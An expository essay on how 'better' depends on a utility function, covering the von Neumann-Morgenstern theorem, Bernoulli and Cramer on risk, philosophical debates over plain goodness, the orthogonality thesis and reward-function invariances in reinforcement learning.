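# Why "better" depends on a utility function: comparing outcomes, goals and policies

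## What does "better" mean in decision theory?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit its beliefs and desires, whether the agent is a person, a firm or a machine. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all express "better" with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that rank higher. A different ranking gives different numbers and may change which option is best. How much follows from this dependence is disputed, both in ethics and in the design of artificial agents. The dispute is hard to follow without a few definitions and one theorem from the 1940s.

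### Outcomes, prospects and preferences

An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in enough detail to include everything that matters to the comparison. "She wins 100" is a full description if only money matters, but if honesty matters too, the description must include whether she cheated.

Agents seldom know exactly what a choice will lead to, so they choose between prospects. A prospect, or lottery, is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A sure thing is a prospect in which one outcome has probability one. Prospects can also be prizes in a further prospect. In an example from *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), one lottery gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives the same outcomes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An agent who faces the first lottery with probability 0.6 and the second with probability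 0.4 in effect faces a single lottery with the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Combining prospects this way is called mixing, and the theorem below depends on it.

A preference ordering is an agent's ranking of options from least to most preferred, with ties allowed. Its basic relation is "at least as preferable as". An agent strictly prefers B to A if B is at least as preferable as A but A is not at least as preferable as B. The agent is indifferent if each is at least as preferable as the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets two conditions on this ranking. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as preferable as A, and C at least as preferable as B, then C is at least as preferable as A.

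Completeness is a stronger requirement than it seems, because indifference is itself a judgement. Someone who has no idea how to weigh justice against mercy is not indifferent between them in the way that someone can be equally happy with an apple or a banana. The encyclopedia's example of a doubtful comparison is between two more people learning to read and two more people living to the age of sixty. For economists who equate preference with choice behaviour, completeness holds automatically, since a person facing two options will end up with one of them. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, so they can allow for gaps in the ranking. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with circular preferences poorer than before.

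### Order and distance

A utility function u represents a preference ordering if, for every pair of options, u(B) is at least as high as u(A) exactly when the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive, because a ranking without gaps or loops puts the options in a line whose places can be numbered.

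This procedure doesn't determine which numbers to use. If 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three options, so do 1, 2 and 1,000. Utility of this kind is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers matters. This makes it useless for averaging, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with two gambles that each offer an equal chance of two prizes. The prizes have ordinal utilities of 2 and 4 in the first gamble, and 0 and 5 in the second. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. But raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order and changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now seems better. The averages are meaningless because their ranking changed even though the agent and the prizes stayed the same.

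Comparing gambles requires a cardinal utility function, whose numbers represent the distances between options as well as their order. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the book that founded game theory, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to find those distances by asking an agent about gambles rather than about "how much" it prefers one thing to another. They imagine someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. If this person also prefers a cup of coffee to a glass with an equal chance of holding tea or milk, then coffee is closer to tea than to milk on the person's utility scale.

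Asking the same question with other probabilities gives exact numbers. Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The encyclopedia's method is to offer a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities, and to adjust the chances until the traveller is indifferent. If the traveller is indifferent when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. The two scales contain the same information, because each value on the second is four times the value on the first, plus one.

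Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare measuring utility with the history of measuring temperature. When people knew only that one body felt warmer than another, temperature was ordinal. Gas thermometers then fixed the relative size of temperature differences, leaving only the zero and the unit to convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. In roughly the same way, preferences over mixtures fix the relative size of differences in utility.

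### The representation theorem

All this assumes that an agent ranks gambles by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from conditions on the agent's preferences. Modern statements use four such conditions, called axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to all prospects, and the other two concern mixing prospects.

Under the continuity axiom, if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as preferable as B. Many people say they would refuse a gamble between death and a gain of ten dollars at any odds, which seems to violate the axiom. Yet according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

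Under the independence axiom, an agent's preference between A and B stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third prospect C. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally weighted coins. One pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails; the other pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted, because both pay chocolate on tails. Independence is the most contested of the four axioms, and many people's choices violate it in well-known cases. The 1944 book has no axiom of that name. It defines mixing as an operation on utilities, so equally preferable prospects are interchangeable within a mixture from the start.

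The theorem concerns expected utility, the average of the utilities of a prospect's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

An agent's preferences over prospects satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility.

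In outline, the proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any outcome x in between and some lottery between the best and the worst. The utility u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, the agent is also indifferent when each outcome of a prospect is replaced by its matching lottery. The result is a single lottery between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where pᵢ is the probability of xᵢ in the original prospect. This sum is the original prospect's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, it ranks prospects by expected utility.

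The second half of the theorem is about uniqueness. Multiplying u by a positive number a and adding a constant b, which is called a positive affine transformation, turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b, so it preserves every comparison. Only positive affine transformations do this, because once the numbers for the best and worst outcomes are fixed, the agent's preferences determine all the others, as they did for Bangkok. Two utility functions that are not positive affine transformations of each other therefore represent different rankings of prospects, even if they rank all the sure outcomes the same way. Li has written out both halves of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so disagreement about expected utility is about the axioms or what the numbers mean.

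The theorem fixes an option's utility only relative to other options, and it gives no way to compare utilities between people. Two travellers may rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff identically and accept the same gambles among them, while one thinks of Cardiff as a dream come true and the other as the least bad of three poor choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether their axioms had assumed the use of averages from the start, and acknowledged that they had in practice defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". This definition leaves open whether utility also measures how good an outcome is.

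### Policies and rewards

Artificial agents usually face long series of choices, and for these the theory has its own vocabulary. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, possibly at random. A reward function R gives a number to each single step, that is, to taking a certain action in a certain state. The sum of these rewards serves as the utility of the whole course of events:

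r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards it collects. As Murphy notes, choosing the policy with the highest value maximises expected utility. The policy and the environment together produce a prospect over courses of events, and the reward function provides the utilities. Bowling and colleagues therefore compare policies "under the goal g" or "under a reward r", and include g or r in the comparison symbol.

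### 100 for sure, or an even chance of 250

The choice of utility function can matter with as few as two options. Option A gives 100 for sure, and option B gives an even chance of 0 or 250.

| Utility function | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = x | 100 | 125 | B |
| u(x) = 2x + 5 | 205 | 255 | B |
| u(x) = √x | 10 | about 7.9 | A |

The function in the second row is a positive affine transformation of the one in the first, so it must rank the options the same way. The square root function is not such a transformation. It increases with x, so it ranks sure sums in the same order as u(x) = x, but it spaces them differently. The step from 0 to 100 adds 10 units of utility, while the longer step from 100 to 250 adds only about 5.8, so the chance of the larger prize does not make up for the risk of getting nothing. Under the square root function,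 the gamble is only as good as a sure 62.5.

The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer tried the square root as a utility function in a letter of 1728, included in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). The letter discusses a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays one coin, on the second two, on the third four, and so on. The average payment is infinite, yet Cramer observed that no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play. If the value of money is proportional to the square root of the amount, so that 40 million gives twice the pleasure of 10 million, the game is worth slightly less than 3 coins. Cramer did not claim that this function was correct, and he doubted that anyone could find a very reasonable one.

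Ten years later Nicolas's cousin Daniel made the dependence on the person explicit. Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a translation of the Latin paper of 1738, describes a very poor man with a ticket that pays nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal chance. The man could reasonably sell it for 9,000, but a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility the logarithm of total wealth. Under this proposal, option A leaves someone who owns w with w + 100, and option B is worth as much to them as a sure total of √(w(w + 250)). The first amount is larger when w is below 200 and smaller when w is above it, so a person with 100 should take the sure sum and a person with 1,000 should gamble.

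None of these people has necessarily made a mistake. Those who take A and B may agree on the amounts and the odds and both do the arithmetic correctly.

### Better according to what?

"B is better than A" is therefore incomplete without a utility function. It is true according to u(x) = x and false according to u(x) = √x, and these two claims don't contradict each other. *2-Place and 1-Place Words* gives an example of ignoring this kind of dependence. An artist who paints covers for pulp magazines is sure that a bug-eyed monster would find human women more attractive than its own kind, because women's skin is nicer. He treats attractiveness as if it depended only on the thing admired, when it also depends on the admirer. Leaving out the utility function does no harm as long as everyone in the conversation has the same one in mind.

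People can also disagree about which option is better because they assign different probabilities to the outcomes. A lottery's odds are given, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to estimate the weather. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying a longer list of axioms determine a probability function for the agent's beliefs as well as a utility function for its desires. Two climbers with the same utilities but different forecasts may then rank the same climb differently. Seeing the weather may help settle their disagreement, but no such observation can settle one between people whose utility functions are x and √x.

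The definitions and arithmetic above establish the formal claim that a comparison needs a ranking. Without an ordering of outcomes, or a function that represents one, there is no fact about which prospect is better. It does not follow that nothing is simply better than anything else, because that conclusion also needs the philosophical claim that no ranking is the correct one, and arithmetic has no bearing on that. A person can accept the formal claim and still hold that one ranking is correct, for instance the ranking by the total happiness of everyone affected. For that person, "better" on its own means "better according to the correct ranking".

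Philosophers who think this way speak of a betterness relation, a ranking of what is better than what, regardless of what anyone prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes this from preference, which always belongs to some agent, but finds no difference in their logical structure. The same axioms can describe either, and a utility function can represent either. The theorem starts from an ordering and produces a utility function for a miser's preferences or a saint's, provided that they satisfy the axioms, and the proof does not depend on which of the two is right.

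## Is anything better except by some standard?

Several philosophers think it makes no sense to call anything "better" without qualification, even for someone who believes in one correct ranking. Their best-known argument starts from the grammar of the word "good" rather than from preferences or probabilities.

### Red cars and good cars

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach divided adjectives into two kinds. A predicative adjective such as "red" can be separated from its noun, so a red car is a thing that is red and is a car. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, between them they know that it is a red car. But they could not work out that it is a good car from one of them knowing that it is good and the other that it is a car. "Good" is an attributive adjective, like "big", and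 cannot be separated from its noun. A flea is an animal, but a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concluded that nothing is just good or bad. Things are good or bad cars, knives or burglars, and if a speaker leaves out the noun, the listener has to supply it.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson turned this into a test of inferences in her 2008 book, which *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) quotes. A red car that is also a birthday present is a red birthday present, so "red" passes. A good tennis player who also plays chess may be a bad chess player, so "good" fails. Thomson inferred that there is no property of being good. In *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good*, she wrote that there are instead many ways of being good, such as being good at dancing or at carpentry.

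Thomson was arguing against the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that the right action is the one that makes the world as good as possible. Tucker's *Simply Good* quotes her account of Moore's reasoning. Some things are good and others are not, so there is a property of goodness, and therefore also a relation of being better than. An action is then right if it will make the world better than any alternative would. Thomson thought that if there is no such property, Moore's project fails at the start.

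Geach similarly wrote that "event" is too empty a word to supply a standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. The decision theorist's word "outcome" seems just as empty. If so, "B is a better outcome than A" means nothing until someone specifies for whom or for what purpose B is better.

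A utility function is one way to supply a standard, but Geach thought standards came from the kind of thing being judged rather than from anyone's preferences. Someone who doesn't know what a hygrometer is for doesn't really know what the word means, and for someone who does know, "good hygrometer" has nothing to do with tastes. Geach compared "good" to "square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, yet each number has a definite square. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs have different qualities, but whether a given knife is good can be a plain matter of fact. So "better" need not be subjective, even if it always depends on a standard.

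One thing can be simply bigger than another even though nothing is simply big. As Mark Schroeder explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Four Complications about Attributive Good*, an ant can be large for an ant without being large for an animal, but the larger of two ants is also the larger animal. If "good" were exactly like "big", one thing could be simply better than another even though nothing was simply good. But Schroeder finds that "better", unlike "larger", depends on the category used for the comparison. Sue may be a better dancer than Huw but a worse musician, so anyone who asks which of them is better has to say at what. Even that may not be enough, since on one view people rank dancers by different standards in different conversations.

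### The defence of plain goodness

The tennis example shows that "good" is sometimes attributive, but Thomson's conclusion requires that it always is. Almotahari and Hosein illustrate the difference with "famous". Jones can be a famous stamp collector without being famous, but Muhammad Ali was simply famous. "Good" might also be unqualified in "pleasure is good". Geach and Thomson paraphrased such examples, for instance as "pleasure is good for you", but they must then find a hidden qualification in every one and persuade people who never noticed it that it is there. Critics also point out that philosophers need not use ordinary English. If "good" cannot express plain goodness, they can introduce a term that does, as physicists introduced separate terms for two kinds of mass.

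Almotahari and Hosein share Thomson's conclusion and try to repair the argument. They reason that if plain goodness exists, people can think about it and express it by saying "pleasure is good". People should then be able to put the same word before a noun, so that "pleasure is a good sensation" means that pleasure is a sensation and has plain goodness. But "good" never works this way before a noun, as the tennis example suggests, so they conclude that plain goodness does not exist.

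Byrne (2016), in *Might anything be plain good?*, offers "flat" as a counterexample to the repaired argument, which assumed that no adjective can have a meaning on its own that it never has in front of a noun. In front of a noun, "flat" means flat for a thing of that kind, so a flat field may have bumps that would ruin a snooker table. But a geometer who says that a surface is flat can mean that it has no bumps at all. "Good" may also have a separate meaning when it stands alone.

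Tucker defends Moore but concedes part of the case against him. Tucker agrees that no single property belongs to all and only the things that are good in some way. Everything would have such a property, because a thing that was good in no other way would still be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some way. But on Tucker's reading, Moore defined right actions as those with intrinsically better results. Intrinsic goodness depends only on a thing's own nature, so it is no objection to Moore that a good tennis player can be bad at chess.

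*In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland 2015) makes a more positive case for the idea that things can be good "simpliciter", or without qualification. Some people think democracy is good only because of its effects on individuals, and others think it is also good apart from those effects. Retributivists think it would be good to punish a terrible wrongdoer even if the punishment benefited no one. If the idea of unqualified goodness were a confusion, these people would be talking nonsense or failing to disagree with their opponents, rather than merely being mistaken. And "it's good that the Nazis lost the war" does not seem to mean only that their defeat was good for a lot of people.

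These examples put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that talk of plain goodness is meaningless. They do not show that anything is plainly good, since people can argue sensibly about things that turn out not to exist. Cosker-Rowland sets aside both that wider doubt and the theory that all evaluative words are relative to ends.

### Unstated ends

The philosopher Stephen Finlay developed that theory in his 2014 book *Confusion of Tongues*. According to Gregory's (2015) review, Finlay holds that to call something good is, very roughly, to say that it makes some outcome more likely. He calls this outcome an end, though it need not be anyone's goal. In Gregory's example, a bystander tells someone kicking a photocopier, "To make it scan, you have to log in first". The sentence only describes how to get a result, but the bystander uses it to recommend logging in. Finlay thinks moral language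 works the same way, except that speakers usually leave the end unstated.

By the same account, B is better than A for an end if the end is more likely given B than given A. In decision theory, this is a ranking by expected utility. The utility function assigns 1 to outcomes in which the end comes about and 0 to all others, so a prospect's expected utility is the probability of the end. A single end is only the simplest case. Most utility functions have more than two values, because people care about several things at once and about how much of each they get. Whether B makes an end more likely is again a matter of fact and does not depend on what anyone wants.

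Chrisman, in another review of the book, uses the word "ought" to illustrate Finlay's explanation of why speakers leave out the end that completes their meaning. Max is on the run and wants to avoid arrest. Someone who tells him that he ought to turn himself in, without adding "in order to do what is morally right", talks as if Max already had that end, and so pressures him to adopt it. Naming the end would remove that pressure, because Max could reply that he does not care about it.

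The theory has more trouble with things that people call good for their own sake. Finlay takes the phrase literally, to mean that a thing promotes itself. Everything does that, so he accepts that everything is good for its own sake, and adds that people say so only when they want others to change their goals. Chrisman objects that the matching claim about "ought" makes it true that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake. *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness* (Coffey 2014) avoids the problem by denying that a thing can be good relative to itself, but this means giving up intrinsic goodness altogether. Coffey agrees with the critics that Geach's argument does not show that all goodness is relative. Coffey argues instead that the goodness of parking spaces and routes to work is relative to ends, and that "good" has the same meaning in moral talk, so moral goodness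 must be relative to ends as well. Anyone convinced that some things are good in themselves will reject one of these premises.

Gregory's main worry is that Finlay attends to what people say to each other and neglects what they think. A person who reflects on how to live and changes their mind will probably act differently afterwards, even though nobody has pressured them. Dowell argues in *Finlay's Methodology* that Finlay's theory cannot be correct as an analysis of what the words mean, and that a method that did not rely on such analyses would support it better.

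### Which comes first, preference or betterness?

Even if it makes sense to call an outcome better without reference to any standard, decision theory might not need the idea. The Humean view, named after David Hume, starts from an agent's preferences. A utility function measures those preferences, and a rational choice is one that maximises expected utility, whether or not the outcomes are good.

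In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, John Broome (1999) starts instead from the betterness relation, and points out that this relation is ordinary. People wonder whether it would be better to move to a new job, and debate the best way to cope with the suffering of refugees.

The axioms have a different status when they describe betterness rather than preference. A person can have circular preferences, even if they are irrational. Broome holds that circular betterness is logically impossible because every comparative is transitive. For example, if A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, then A must be heavier than C. Broome (1991), in *The Coherence of Good*, argues that betterness satisfies the rest of the expected utility axioms too. The most direct argument would identify each betterness relation with the preferences of some rational person, but he finds that this cannot completely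 succeed. If he is right, a theory of betterness needs some support beyond a theory of rational preference.

### What the numbers measure

The word "utility" makes these two starting points hard to tell apart. Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use it both for the numbers that represent a person's preferences and for the person's good or wellbeing, as when they add up utilities to evaluate a policy. Anyone who switches between the two meanings assumes that whatever a person prefers is better for that person.

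People who use expected utility may also assume, without noticing, that the numbers representing someone's preferences among gambles measure how much good the outcomes contain. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, because Daniel Bernoulli seems to have made it in 1738. The word "utility" did not mislead Bernoulli, who wrote in Latin about *emolumentum*. Broome would translate that as "good" or "benefit", and thinks "utility", used in the 1954 translation, is a bad choice.

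If w is a person's good and u is the person's utility, the hypothesis is that

u = aw + b

where a is positive. It implies that risk to a person's good is neither good nor bad in itself. In one of Broome's examples, the goodness of a day is the number of hours that someone spends thinking through deep problems in philosophy. Under the hypothesis, one hour for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Broome finds this unattractive, because the safe option may well be better. It would be better if utility were, say, the square root of good: the certain hour would have a utility of 1, and the gamble an expected utility of about 0.71.

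The choice between 100 for sure and an even chance of 0 or 250 has the same ambiguity. A person whose utility function is √x takes the sure sum. This may be because each extra unit of money does the person less good than the one before, or because every unit does the same amount of good and the person dislikes putting that good at risk. Both explanations predict the same choice in every gamble over money, so such choices cannot show which is true.

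The economist Kenneth Arrow saw in 1951 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not settle which scale measures utility. In a passage that Broome quotes, Arrow says one could replace their utility scale with its square and describe the individual as maximising the expected value of the square root of utility. The traveller who put Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 0.75 and Cardiff at 1 would then put Bangkok at 0.5625, but would behave in the same way. A 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam would still be exactly as attractive as Bangkok, because the square root of 0.5625 is 0.75.

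This is consistent with the theorem's claim that the scale is unique apart from its zero and its unit. That claim covers only functions whose expected value the agent maximises, and the agent does not maximise the expected value of the squared scale. Arrow granted that the original scale makes the laws of rational behaviour especially convenient to state, but he saw no special ethical significance in it. He added that giving it such significance would let people's tastes for gambling govern how a society distributes its income.

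One defence of Bernoulli's hypothesis relies on more than terminology. Suppose that getting y for certain is better for someone than an even chance of x or z, where x is better than y and z is worse. The possible loss from y to z then evidently counts for more than the possible gain from y to x. Perhaps calling the loss larger means only that it counts for more in this way. If so, such comparisons give "amount of good" its meaning, and expected utility therefore measures amounts of good.

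Broome considers this a weak argument by itself, since the gamble may be worse simply because risk is bad. He thinks it becomes much stronger if the same numbers also determine how to weigh one person's good against another's, as a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies under certain assumptions. But he does not think it compels anyone to accept the hypothesis. Until someone settles the matter, a utility function can rank prospects correctly by their goodness and still be a poor guide to how much better one prospect is than another.

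### Can preferences do without goodness?

Humeans can accept all of this and reply that utility measures only preference. Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that utility cannot measure even preference as Humeans understand it. In ordinary English, to prefer one thing to another is either to like it more or to choose it, and Wedgwood finds that even a rational person's likings and choices do not obey the axioms.

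It isn't irrational to enjoy a man's company because he is witty and also dislike it because he is callous. But a person who likes A more than B in one way and B more than A in another has no single ranking for a utility function to represent.

What someone can reasonably choose depends on what else is available. Wedgwood borrows an example from Broome in which a career in the army and a career in the church are so different that neither is better. They are not equally good either, since an extra 500 dollars of army pay would not make the army better than the church. Someone with only these two options can reasonably find both acceptable. If the better-paid army career also becomes available, the ordinary army career is no longer acceptable, but the church still is. The person now favours the church over the ordinary army career, but did not before. A utility function gives each option one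 number, whatever the alternatives, so it cannot represent both situations.

One could reply that an army career with a better-paid alternative is a different option from an army career without one. Wedgwood answers that the representation theorem needs the same outcomes to appear in many different lotteries, and describing options this way would prevent that. The theorem also requires a ranking of infinitely many prospects, which he doubts a finite mind could have. Many decision theorists ask only that a rational person's preferences could be extended to such a ranking without becoming incoherent.

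Some writers also use "preference" in a third sense, for a judgement about which option is better. To guide choice, this judgement must be about expected goodness, which is the average of how good an option might be, weighted by how likely the person considers each possibility. Simply believing that A is better than B isn't enough. Someone may think that A is slightly more likely to be better, but only by a little, whereas B, if it is better, is far better. That person should choose B. Rankings by expected goodness automatically satisfy transitivity and independence, just as rankings by expected money do. But Wedgwood concludes that an account of rational choice that begins with expected goodness has no further need for preference or utility.

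Wedgwood's argument assumes that preferences are mental states of a kind that ordinary people recognise. Some theorists reject this and say that a person's preferences are whatever the best interpretation of their behaviour ascribes to them. Wedgwood accepts that this view can be useful in economics, but he wants a theory of when choices are reasonable, and he thinks such a theory must be about real mental states. The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations", which take account of everything the person considers relevant. Wedgwood cannot see how these differ from value judgements. A Humean might answer that someone can evaluate options thoroughly without believing that any of them is objectively better, in which case utility is not redundant.

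Bernoulli's hypothesis also poses a difficulty for Wedgwood's own view. If people can measure goodness before they have a theory of rational choice, it seems reasonable to avoid risking it rather than maximise its expected amount. He recognises this and proposes that rational agents maximise the expectation of a particular kind of value, which he calls choiceworthiness.

### One ranking for every mind?

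Even if some betterness relation does come before anyone's preferences, it might be only one of many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, suggests why a person's own ranking can look like the only one. In *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, the source of the story about the magazine artist and the monster, he compares the artist's mistake to currying, a programming technique that supplies a function's inputs one at a time. Giving the function "plus" only the number 2 produces a new function that adds 2 to any number. Giving "attractiveness" only the artist as its admirer produces a fixed function of whatever the artist looks at. The admirer is no longer an input to this new function, so the artist easily forgets that other admirers have different ones.

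Yudkowsky considers it equally valid to say that "attractive" requires an admirer to be specified or that the artist and the monster use the same word for different fixed functions. Utility functions are similar to these fixed functions. The function √x depends only on the amount of money, not on who is choosing, so even people who would gamble on the 250 can agree that it ranks the sure 100 higher.

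With "better", it is less clear that the choice makes no difference. If each speaker means "better according to my own utility function", two people who argue about whether punishment is good in itself are not contradicting each other. Cosker-Rowland found this kind of result hard to accept. To disagree, they need a common question, such as which function is correct.

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that whether an argument is compelling depends on the mind that hears it, so even a correct ranking would not convince everyone who understood it. If a trillion bits are enough to describe a mind, there are about two to the power of a trillion possible minds, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. He also argues that, because a mind is a physical system, if one mind accepts an argument, someone could build a very similar one that does not. If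 a transistor in the first mind puts out +3 volts when that mind assents, the builder could add a mechanism to the second that changes the output to −3 volts at that moment.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related claim in 2012, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. So a machine could be superb at all of these and have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which goals are right, so it is compatible with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks.

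Yudkowsky's practical concern is that some people expect any sufficiently advanced AI to discover the true morality by itself, so that nobody has to program it in. A reader who leaned towards moral realism defended a version of this hope in a comment on his essay. The reader argued that humans may have only a poor grasp of the best way to live, and that an AI that knew a great deal about human moral opinions might work out who is right. Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgement and where the code would come from. The reader replied that if people already knew, the AI would not be smarter than they are. That may be true, but it gives no reason to expect that a particular machine would look for the correct ranking, or act on it after finding it.

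Even if every ranking would fail to move some possible mind, it does not follow that no ranking is correct. That conclusion needs the extra premise that a correct ranking would move every possible mind, and Yudkowsky's own examples are evidence against this premise. Some possible mind would refuse to believe that the sky is blue. Someone who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel might, by a standard rule, put the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7, while a mind with stranger initial assumptions can follow the laws of probability perfectly and arrive at 2/7. Their disagreement does not make the colours of the remaining balls a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky himself concludes that objectivity, whatever it is, cannot consist in the power to persuade all possible minds.

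A sceptic can still distinguish the barrel from the ranking. If most of the balls are red, the strange mind will keep losing bets it wanted to win, whereas a machine that wants only paperclips, and gets them, has not failed at anything it cares about. Realists can answer that people may be wrong without ever suffering for it, for instance about a distant event that left no trace. They then have to explain how anyone could discover which ranking is correct, since having the wrong one would not make anyone lose bets.

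Realists also disagree about whether the correct ranking has to motivate those who know it. Geach thought that "Why should I?" is a fair question, and that the only relevant answer appeals to something the questioner wants. He believed there was such an answer, because everyone has to choose how to act and so has a use for knowing which ways of acting are good. But his standard was for a good human act, and he admitted that a standard is much harder to derive from "human act" than from a word like "knife". It is also unclear why a nonhuman mind should care about that standard. Other realists, called externalists, deny that moral knowledge has to motivate anyone. A person can know that an act is cruel and wrong and do it anyway, and on this view the paperclip machine could know the correct ranking of outcomes and go on making paperclips.

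## How closely do rankings and utility functions match?

If a machine ranks outcomes only by how many paperclips they contain, the number of paperclips can be its utility function. Twice that number would give the same ranking, so many functions can express one ranking. Some rankings can't be expressed by any utility function. People seem to have some rankings of this kind, and a designer might want a machine to have others.

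### One ranking, many reward functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that only positive affine transformations of a utility function preserve its ranking of prospects. A reward function can change in more ways without changing its ranking of policies, because it scores single steps and a policy's value depends only on the expected discounted sum of those scores. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by positive scaling, S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

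Positive scaling multiplies every reward, and so every policy's value, by the same positive number c:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c · R₁(s, a, s′)

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. If S′ is the state that follows, which may be a matter of chance, then for every s and a

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

Suppose a walk is equally likely to end in rain or sunshine. One reward function gives the walk 4 in either weather, and another gives it 8 in rain and 0 in sunshine. Both give it 4 on average, so every policy has the same value under both functions.

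Potential shaping uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds a term to the reward for every step:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a course of events that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second also adds γ²Φ(s₂), which the third subtracts, and so on. After n steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. The value of every policy that starts in s₀ therefore shifts by −Φ(s₀). If the starting state is random, the shift is the average of −Φ over the starting states, which is also the same for all policies. Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case, in which Φ equals −k/(1 − γ) everywhere.

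Engineers use potential shaping to encourage an agent's progress without changing its goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. If improvement earns a reward and backsliding carries no penalty, the best plan is to improve, backslide and improve again forever. Potential shaping removes this loophole because it penalizes every step back. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is a ranking of policies. They liken two functions that differ by potential shaping to "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex", which have the same meaning.

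### Inferring goals from behaviour

The traveller's choices between Bangkok and various lotteries revealed a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, similarly tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour over many steps. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so some remain possible however long the observer watches. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds.

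Perfect behaviour shows which actions are best in each state, but not how the other policies rank. Someone who always cycles to work evidently puts cycling first, but we can't tell from this whether they prefer the bus or the car.

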